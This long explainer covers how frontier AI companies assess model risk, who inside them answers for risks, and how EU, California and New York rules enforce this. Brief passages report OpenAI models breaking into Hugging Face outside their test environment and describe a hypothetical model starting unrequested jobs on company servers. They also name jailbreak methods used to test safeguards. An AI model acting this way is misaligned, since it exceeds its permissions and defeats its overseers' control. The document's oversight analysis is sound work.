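# Corporate accountability and independent experts in the continuous evaluation of AI risk

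## How AI companies assess the risks of their models

An AI risk assessment is an attempt to establish what harm an AI model could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the model is safe enough to develop further, use or sell. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, do most of this work for their own models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Outsiders also take part, but usually late and at the developer's invitation. Since 2025, new laws, codes and voluntary agreements have begun to change how outsiders take part.

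AI companies assess risk using a process taken from older industries. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each outcome would be, compares the estimates with its limit, and reduces whatever exceeds it. The maker of an infusion pump can do this for a product with one purpose, but the same frontier model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about viruses. Its abilities also depend on how a user words a request and what tools the user connects. Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating misuse of such systems immature.

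### Severe risks and ordinary faults

Most failures of AI models are minor. A model invents a citation, gets a date wrong or writes code that crashes. Somebody notices, and the developer fixes the problem in the next version, much as any software company would. Developers can rely on failures to reveal problems because each one does little harm. This approach doesn't work for harms so large that even the first case would be unacceptable.

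According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without supervision; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that is already public does not count. The European Union's rules for the most advanced models cover a broader range of risks, including harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

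The same flaw can be an ordinary product fault or a severe risk, depending on what the model has access to. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's file after being told to leave it alone is a faulty product. A model that disregards instructions in the same way could be a severe risk if it runs on its developer's own servers and has permission to change them. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, acting on their own and outside their test environment, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

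### One model, from training to its later updates

AI developers set the rules for judging a new model before they train it. The rules are in the developer's safety framework, a published document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for, what results call for which safeguards, and who decides. (State laws call it a "frontier AI framework".) The core rules take an if-then form. For instance, if tests show that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards and check that they work before it goes further. The developer writes these rules and can rewrite them, but from 2028 Illinois will require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

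Training takes weeks or months, and during that time the developer's staff can test saved copies of the unfinished model for early signs that it is on course to cross one of the framework's thresholds. The developer need tell few outsiders about the training run, but it must notify the European Commission if it knows it is building one of the most advanced models. The company decides whether to continue training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company sometimes paced its progress by not training a model at all (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

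The main tool at this stage, and again before release, is the capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something dangerous, regardless of whether it would agree to. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes one for biological weapons. Experts first identify the bottleneck, meaning the abilities someone would need to build such a weapon. Testers then write questions about laboratory procedures at that level of difficulty and see how well the model answers them. For cyberattacks, developers use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

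Both kinds of score need interpretation. Questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology that any good textbook contains. Capture-the-flag results may reflect skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking real networks. A test can be so easy that a high score is no sign of danger, or so hard that a model fails it while already being useful to an attacker. Small changes to the prompt, the scoring method or the setting that controls how random the model's answers are also affect scores. During training, the people who interpret the results work for the developer.

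Once a model is good enough to be useful, the developer's staff start using it for research, coding and operations, often well before customers can. This is called internal use. The biology questions matter less at this stage because the users are employees. It matters more whether the model follows its instructions, stays within its permissions and leaves the monitoring software alone. Company teams usually test for this, and managers decide how much access the model gets. The law covers internal use only indirectly. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so giving it to the company's own engineers would not count. However, LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill as both chambers passed it, lists the risks of internal use among the topics that a developer's framework must address.

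Developers test a model most intensively before release, when they repeat the capability evaluations on the nearly finished version. If the model crosses a threshold in the framework, they add safeguards and test those too. To check whether the safeguards hold against people who want to defeat them, a tester might present a request for a dangerous recipe as a scene in a film script, or break it into a dozen harmless-looking questions, and count how often the model complies. The Frontier Model Forum describes both the capability tests and the safeguard tests that follow as the work of internal teams.

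External evaluators, people or organizations outside the developer that test models or examine safeguards, most often take part during risk assessment. They may rerun the company's tests to check the results, try their own methods, or supply knowledge the company lacks. Developers decide when to involve them and how deep their evaluation goes. Much of the outside scrutiny so far has therefore consisted of pre-release review, a single assessment made shortly before a model is offered to the public.

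The company's leadership then decides whether the risk that remains after the safeguards is acceptable. It may decide it is not. Rugaber and colleagues reported that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. If leadership accepts the risk, the developer normally publishes the model with a system card, which describes what the model is for, what its limits are and how it did in testing. A reader of the card for our imaginary model might learn that the model stayed below the framework's line for biological weapons, that testers got past its safeguards in a small share of attempts, and that one outside group had access for two weeks. Real cards vary in how much they contain. Ziosi and colleagues find the adoption of such documents uneven, and add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems.

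Developers keep changing a model after first assessing it. They retrain it on new data, connect it to email or a web browser, or loosen a filter that annoyed customers. Any of these changes can affect what the model is able to do or what it will agree to do. The same internal teams usually test the new version, and the developer first decides whether a change is big enough to need a full assessment. The state laws require a new public report before the release of a "substantially modified" model, so whether a developer must publish one depends largely on how "substantially" is interpreted.

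A developer can keep its overall risk assessment up to date with a risk report, which is a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose at a stated date. The report can cover models in internal use as well as those on sale. It might center on a claim such as "this model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon". It then gives the test results that support the claim, the assumptions behind those results (for example, that the testers got the best out of the model, or that nobody can copy it and strip out the safeguards), and the conditions under which the claim holds. Unlike a system card, which describes a model at its release, a risk report argues for a conclusion about danger, and readers can assess whether that conclusion follows.

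### Why developers assess themselves

AI developers became the judges of their own models by default, because they have the models. A frontier model is a very large file of numbers on the developer's servers, and the company guards it closely because anyone who stole it could run the model without safeguards. Outsiders can test only the version the developer makes available, through the channel it provides.

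Developers also have the information that outsiders need to check their tests. To repeat a test properly, an outsider needs a near-identical copy of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes are often difficult to obtain. Some of this material is commercially sensitive, and a full repeat takes a lot of time and computing power. Governments can lack information too. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

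Most of the people who know best how to get a model to show its full abilities work for the companies that build such models. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. The Forum's members are AI companies with an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-society group with no models to sell, gives a similar account of the science. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend. However, on classified or highly specialised subjects, especially weapons, a government laboratory may know things that no AI company does.

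### The conflict of interest

AI companies judge whether their own models are safe enough to sell. They also want to sell those models, so they have a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest and careful.

Suppose a company's framework requires costly safeguards for any model that scores 60 percent on a biology test, and a new model scores 57 after a week of testing. With another week and better prompts, the testers might have got 62, or 57 again. But more testing means a delay while competitors ship, and the company can stop at 57 without breaking a rule or lying. An assessment involves many such choices, including which tests to run, how hard to push the model, and whether to treat a strange result as a warning or a glitch. If every doubtful call leans slightly towards release, together they can produce a badly wrong answer that no single person chose, and an outsider who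 reads only the final score can't tell whether this has happened.

The developer collects the revenue from a release, while a severe failure would mostly harm other people. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that a race between developers leads to unsafe decisions, and that the public bears the consequences. Pascal wants liability and regulation instead of promises.

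Developers have their own reasons to be careful. A disaster would ruin the company that caused it, and OpenAI has halted a rollout on safety grounds. But such cases don't show how often developers faced similarly close decisions and chose to launch. The Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside assessment could reduce the conflict of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. The Frontier Model Forum accepts outside assessors as a complement to internal work but not as a replacement for it. There is little dispute that outsiders have something to add, but there is disagreement over how much they get to see, when they see it, and what happens if they object.

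### The rules that now apply

Six instruments come up again and again in that disagreement.

- The EU AI Act is binding law. Its duties on the most advanced models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).
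- The EU's Code of Practice, which dates from 10 July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been binding since 1 January 2026 and was the first state law of its kind, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).
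- New York's RAISE Act becomes binding on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) records.
- Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, also becomes binding on 1 January 2027, but Levi and colleagues note that its best-known duty, a yearly independent audit, starts only in 2028.
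- The White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, of 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

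The same three questions arise under all of these arrangements, whether or not they are legally binding. Who is accountable if a model proves more dangerous than its developer judged? At which points between the first training run and the latest update must someone outside the company examine the model? How often must the developer reassess whether the risk is acceptable, given that the model, its safeguards and its users keep changing?

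## Who inside the company answers for a risk

### What it means to be accountable

A person is accountable for a risk if they must explain how they handled it to someone entitled to ask, and will face consequences if the explanation is poor. These can range from a lost bonus to dismissal, plus fines and personal liability where the law provides for them. Accountability in this sense belongs to a named person. The statement that "the company is accountable" may matter in court, but the board can't tell from it whom to question.

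Suppose an engineer runs the biology tests on a new model and makes a mistake in the scoring script, so the model goes on sale with a dangerous ability that nobody noticed. The engineer's mistake caused the failure. But the head of research was the risk owner for biological misuse, the named person who had to manage that risk, and so has to explain to the board why nobody checked a script on which the release depended. Never having heard of the script would be a poor excuse, because arranging for someone to check it was part of the job. Legal liability is a separate matter. A court might order the company, but neither employee, to pay damages, and the board might dismiss the head of research over a near miss that broke no law.

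Real decisions about frontier models involve far more people than this. One team gathers the training data. Others write the tests, run them and build the filters. Policy staff interpret the safety framework, and a product manager sets the release date. If the release goes badly, each of them can truthfully say that they did their part and that the decision was not theirs. Political theorists call this the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to an outcome, sometimes none of them answers for it. For instance, half a dozen people may have made the small choices behind a biology score of 57 against a limit of 60.

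Naming a risk owner helps only if the owner has some power. Someone who can't see the test results, pay for more testing or delay a launch can't manage the risk, and a company could appoint such a person just to take the blame. The owner also needs to answer to someone who isn't trying to meet the same launch date.

### The four roles in the EU Code

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has detailed rules on how to divide this work. They are in Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers "systemic" risks, the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The chapter distinguishes between a company's executive function, which sets strategy and runs the business from day to day, and its supervisory function, which watches over the executives. In an American company the supervisors are roughly the board of directors. Commitment 8 then sets out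 four roles:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership belongs to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They hand parts of it down to managers in charge of particular research areas or products.
- Support and monitoring, which includes conducting risk assessments, belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. This person must not also run research, product development or any other core business that may produce the risk.
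- Assurance belongs to someone such as a chief audit executive, who tells the board or independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate. An internal audit team supports this person, with outside help where appropriate.

The head of product owns the risk because they make the decisions that create it. If a safety department owned it instead, the product side could treat safety as somebody else's problem. But few people have more reason to want the launch than the head of product, and because of this conflict of interest, a separate executive monitors the risk.

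Banks and other large organisations use a similar scheme, the three lines model. The first line is the managers who run the business and own its risks, the second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge those managers, and the third is the internal auditors who check the work of both. Ownership in the Code corresponds to the first line, support and monitoring to the second, and assurance to the third. The board sits above all three, but the chief risk officer is on the executive team and in most companies would report to the chief executive. Only the internal auditors can reach the board without going through management.

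The Code also requires the company's leadership to ensure that the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety testers and researchers compete for the same chips. Signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture" as well. The Code's examples include leaders who explain the framework to staff, anonymous surveys in which staff report feeling comfortable raising concerns, pay and other incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against anyone who, on reasonable grounds, takes information about a systemic risk to the authorities.

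CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that the chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice, but the chapter still leaves companies considerable room to choose how they comply. A company that fills the four roles as described is presumed to comply, but it may choose another arrangement and defend it. The signs of a healthy culture are only examples. Smaller companies can give the oversight role to a single board member and do without an internal auditor, provided the board periodically assesses how the company manages risk. The European Commission may know who is responsible for a risk when the public doesn't, because signatories must describe in their frameworks how they allocate responsibility but need to publish only a summary, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

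### How internal audit would work

Of the four roles, assurance is the least familiar in AI companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could work. Internal auditors examine how an organisation governs itself, manages its risks and controls its operations, and they report directly to the board. The profession dates from the 1930s and is standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. In principle, internal auditors have unrestricted access to internal information, which few outsiders get.

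The chief audit executive identifies the company's largest risks and proposes a plan of what to examine over the coming months. The board approves the plan, and the auditors carry it out. In an AI company they could work at three levels. They could examine the models, checking whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what a model can really do and whether the filters withstand attack. They could examine the systems around the models, such as access controls on unreleased models, logs, and protection against theft. Or they could examine governance, meaning who may approve a release, how staff report bad news to their superiors, and who can override a safeguard. In a governance audit, they might check the records of the last five releases to see whether the right person signed off on each one before launch and had the test results when doing so.

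Auditing the models examines the danger most directly, but Gomez and colleagues find that it costs the most, slows releases the most and goes out of date the fastest, as people find new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits are cheap and go out of date slowly, since companies seldom change who decides what. However, a company can follow a flawless procedure and still release a dangerous model because the decision relied on a bad test. An auditor who looked only at governance would miss the bad test.

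It is also hard to decide how often to audit. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who visited once a year would find about three new ones each time. More frequent audits would catch new models sooner but take more of the developers' and safety teams' time. The company must also decide who does the auditing. Its own auditors keep confidential information inside the company but may hesitate to criticise their employer, while outside firms can criticise more freely but need access to that information. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with a chief audit executive on the staff who brings in outside specialists.

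Their analysis draws on auditing standards and theory. They find little evidence that anyone yet provides this kind of check on a frontier developer's overall governance or on whether it follows its own safety framework. They also repeat Jonas Schuett's warning, from an earlier study, that genuine independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

### Who decides at Anthropic

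Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), assigns decisions about risk jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. In the version of 8 July 2026, Anthropic's own experts draft a risk report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer receive both the report and the criticism. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. They share the report, their decision and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have approved the report.

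As an exception, the board and the Trust must both approve the report when a major part of the case for going ahead is that the model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose the same risk. This exception makes sense because every company in a race could make the same argument about the others. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy's February 2026 version, Anthropic can also use the reports to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even while it proceeds.

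Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy, oversees its resources and receives reports of violations. Under the three lines model, these duties would belong to different people, because an officer who has approved a release is poorly placed to hear complaints about it. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by letting staff report anonymously and choose to go to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member is among those who receive it. At least 200 employees also see the full risk report, so many people could challenge a misleading one.

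The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its flotation in November 2026, describes a special class of share that generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Through a jointly owned company, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale.

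Outside shareholders therefore have little power to force or block a release by Anthropic. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) noted that it was set to become the most valuable company of this kind. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report relaying TechCrunch, this status protects the board from lawsuits by angry investors when it puts AI safety ahead of returns.

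The Trust has less control over the release of a model than its power to choose directors might suggest. It has no vote on a risk report, outside the exception for arguments about competitors. It can ask for an outside review of a report and must approve the reviewers, powers that Anthropic (2026) added in April. Its choice of directors is also limited. For one "designated" seat among the Trust's four, 凤凰网 reports, the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's candidate, or a removal that alleges no misconduct, and put the question to an employee vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

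Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. According to the prospectus, the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. 凤凰网 lists one vacancy and four trustees: a global health specialist, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a Harvard physicist. They seem well qualified to notice if a chief executive is hiding something from the board, but they would probably need the outside reviewers to tell whether a biology test was too easy.

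### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework relies more on committees. Under the 2025 rules quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence on a model's abilities and on the risk left after safeguards. The group made recommendations but could not stop a launch. OpenAI's leadership made the decision and could do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the leadership and could review decisions and demand reports. The board could reverse a decision "where necessary", so it could stop a launch if it found out in time.

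Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published much less about who decides. Stelling and colleagues found that its 2025 framework referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without specifying them. A reader of that framework could not tell who would answer for a mistake, though Google may well have a clear internal chain of command, as large companies usually do.

### How the published frameworks score

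Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, examined the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish one. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each criterion from 0 (no mention) to 100 (an exemplary provision), and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". One researcher drafted the governance scores, and two others reviewed all the results.

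Overall scores range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Governance scores range from 7 to 49 percent, with a median of 20 percent. The governance criteria cover how the company makes decisions, who advises and challenges management, internal and external audit, board oversight, risk culture, and openness about all of these. The table shows the scores, in percent, for the criteria closest to the Code's roles.

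| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Means of challenging management | 25 | 50 | 10 or less |
| Internal audit | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| Board risk committee | 25 | 90 | 10 or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75 | 0 | 10 |
| All governance criteria | 49 | 35 | 12 |

Anthropic had a named officer and an outside trust but no board committee for risk, while OpenAI had the committee and an advisory group but no single officer. Neither had much internal audit, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on it. Most did better on their rules for deciding whether a model may go ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50. The companies had mostly written down how to reach a decision but said much less about who could object to it.

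A company that combined the best provisions from all twelve companies would score 75 on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem here is getting companies to adopt known practices, since banks and airlines worked out long ago how to run a risk committee. Analyzing AI risks is harder, and the best provisions combined would score only 39 on it.

The scores measure documents, so a company can score well on promises it breaks, or badly despite careful habits if its framework is vague. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document reporting its test results, despite a commitment to share such results. They also give credit for a promise to hire auditors, although they cannot judge whether the auditors would be any good. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta scores 21 and Google DeepMind 20 in their study,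 but Meta scores 5 and Google DeepMind 20 in another rating, AI Lab Watch. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came second on governance. The study discloses this, but it is still a reason to treat G42's governance score with some caution.

The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026 and has updated four times since, so its score of 49 applies to rules no longer in force. The rewrite dropped Anthropic's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, and the company published its reasons at length. Later versions strengthened the Trust, so a new score could be higher or lower. xAI had already revised its framework in August 2025, replacing "would" with "may" in several places and dropping a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. It gave no clear justification, and its scores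 fell.

### A threshold crossed two days before launch

A hypothetical developer has signed the Code and filled all four roles. Its new model is due to go on sale on Thursday. On Tuesday morning, a tester finds that the model scored 63 percent on the biology test, and the company's framework requires extra safeguards for scores of 60 percent or higher.

The tester has to report the result to the risk owner and the chief risk officer that day, because it isn't the tester's job to decide whether three points matter.

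The risk owner, here the head of product, must now show that the extra safeguards are already in place and working or stop the launch. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Two days will rarely be enough for that, so the head of product will usually have to postpone the launch and explain the delay to customers and the chief executive. The head of product may also have a sales target that depends on launching on Thursday.

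The chief risk officer therefore checks the result separately. Some of the questions may have leaked into the training data, which would inflate the score. A rerun is reasonable, but it needs staff and computing power at short notice, so the Code's rule on resources matters here. If the company reruns only the tests with bad results, however, some will pass by luck. The officer should record the 63 before anyone repeats the test, treat the model as over the threshold in the meantime, and ask whether a 57 would have got the same scrutiny.

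The members of the board committee should hear about the result before Thursday and ask who is deciding, on what evidence, and under what pressure. They don't need to judge questions about pathogens. The Code requires them to oversee the process, but not to sign off on the launch.

Internal auditors do most of their work afterwards. They check that the company kept a record of the first score, the rerun and the reasons for the decision, and that these match what the board heard. They might also ask why the test finished only two days before launch. Whoever drew up the schedule, probably months earlier, left no time to respond to a bad result and should have to explain why.

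### When the chief executive overrules the safety officer

Suppose the chief risk officer concludes that the 63 is right and the safeguards are too weak, but the chief executive launches anyway. Decisions can still be accountable in this case. Chief executives often overrule their advisers, and one who does so openly answers for the result. Accountability fails if the file shows only that "the company" approved the launch, or if nobody above the chief executive hears about the objection.

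The Code doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto. It lists open challenge and sufficient independence for risk staff among its signs of a healthy culture, but these may not protect the officer much if the chief executive sets the officer's pay. The officer's best protection is a board committee that expects to hear from the officer directly.

At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, and the policy's governance rules don't cover a disagreement between them. Presumably both must agree, which would let the officer block a release. But the rules also don't say who may replace the officer, and a veto would offer little protection if the officer could be quickly removed. The board would at least learn of the dispute after the approval, when it receives the decision and the internal criticism.

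The board's next step could depend on a vacant seat. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the board had seven seats before the flotation, and one of the Trust's four was vacant. 凤凰网 still reported a vacancy in late October. That left three directors from the Trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive broke ties. If the public company kept that rule, the chief executive would cast the deciding vote when the board split evenly over his own decision. The trustees can prevent this by filling the seat.

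OpenAI's 2025 rules are clearer about who answers for a risk. The leadership could ignore its advisers, and the board could reverse the leadership's decisions. However, the board committee's right to ask for reports was useful only if the committee knew there was something to ask about. It would help if any of these companies required that, when the chief executive overrules the safety officer, the officer's objection goes to the board in the officer's own words before the launch.

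### When a warning has no owner

Suppose a clerk who tracks computing costs notices that an AI model's account has been starting small jobs on the company's servers at night. Staff use the model for coding, but no employee seems to have asked for these jobs. The clerk tells the infrastructure team, which files the message as a billing error. The security manager is responsible for keeping outsiders from breaking in, and the research manager for how models behave in tests. Neither is responsible for a model that starts work on its own on the company's machines.

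The problem of many hands arises here too, before any harm has occurred. Each team has a piece of the evidence and a fair reason to think somebody else is responsible for it. The Code states that information about a coming incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

The Code's ownership role is a partial answer. Executives assign parts of a risk to their managers and keep whatever they don't assign. If the head of research divided up the risks of internal use and left this one out, the head of research still owns it. That settles who answers for the gap afterwards, but it doesn't get the message out of the billing queue that night, and the clerk may never have met the head of research.

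Companies could send every such warning to the chief risk officer's team, which would log it, find an owner within a day or two, and stay responsible for it until someone accepted it. But Stelling and colleagues found no established central risk function in any of the twelve frameworks. The companies did even worse on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, with nine scoring zero and none scoring above 10.

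Reporting channels for staff are of limited help because an employee may see a sign of risk without suspecting a violation. Anthropic's channel, among the strongest in the study, is for reporting breaches of its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic lowered the bar by adding a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. But a clerk who sees what looks like an odd bill has no reason to think that anyone has violated anything.

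NVIDIA's framework commits the company to regular safety drills. In such a drill, a developer could send a made-up warning to the wrong team and time how long the warning takes to reach someone responsible for the risk.

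## What makes accountability binding

A developer can name a risk owner in its safety framework and abolish the post a month later. Whether it does so depends largely on how severe the consequences would be and who would bear them.

Suppose a framework promises that the company will rerun its biology tests after every major update, and the company skips a rerun to save a week. Four kinds of rule could help hold the company or its executives accountable. If the promise misled customers, a consumer protection agency could treat it as deception. If a statute required the rerun, a regulator could fine the company. An executive who had signed a statement that the tests took place could also face a penalty. If the law protected the tester who knew about the skipped rerun, the regulator would be more likely to hear of it. The other three rules depend heavily on that protection, because people outside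 the company have little evidence that a test was skipped.

### Promises to the public

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business conduct. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it matters to consumers and would probably mislead a reasonable one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) affirmed in July 2026 that AI products are not exempt.

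A voluntary promise can have legal force once a company publishes it. The law firm Kelley Drye argued this about an earlier round of AI commitments in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*. It pointed out that the FTC had brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies, many of them notoriously vague, though most of its privacy cases ended in settlements.

Safety frameworks are harder to enforce this way than privacy policies. The FTC would have to show that the broken promise mattered to consumers, and a customer who uses a model to write emails may never have heard of the biology tests. For a first deception, the agency can generally obtain only an order, and fines follow only if the company breaks it. The agency also has to choose to bring the case. A company can protect itself by promising less, as xAI did when it replaced "would" with "may" in its framework.

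### What the European Union can do

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company if it finds that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, withheld information or gave misleading answers, ignored a measure the Commission had requested, or refused access to a model. The maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. When the Commission sets the amount, it takes into account any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice.

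A large company might prefer a fine to some of the other measures. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens a case. For example, it can keep a model off the market if the company appears at first sight to have broken the law.

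The same regulation lets the Commission demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and the servers it runs on. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't watch the evaluators work. The developer gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ends, or later if it takes investigative steps in the meantime. It can reopen a closed case if the developer misled it or if the model's risks change significantly.

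So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the European Commission calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice". Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

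The office is small for the job. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* puts its staff at 145, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The campaign group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In an open letter described by Uuk, signatories including Pour Demain warn that the strictest duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

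The EU's rules bind companies' internal governance indirectly, through the Code. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other way.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act both place their main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws require these developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other topics, the internal governance that ensures the company carries out the rest of the framework. California's law doesn't say which roles must exist or require the company to name anyone, so a sentence about "appropriate corporate governance bodies" might well be enough to comply.

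California's law has more force than this suggests, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The skipped biology rerun would then break state law, and the attorney general wouldn't need to show that any customer cared. Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general enforces them. Illinois sets the same penalties and also requires a yearly outside audit.

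| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Internal governance | Four roles in the voluntary Code | Company describes its own practices | Same as California |
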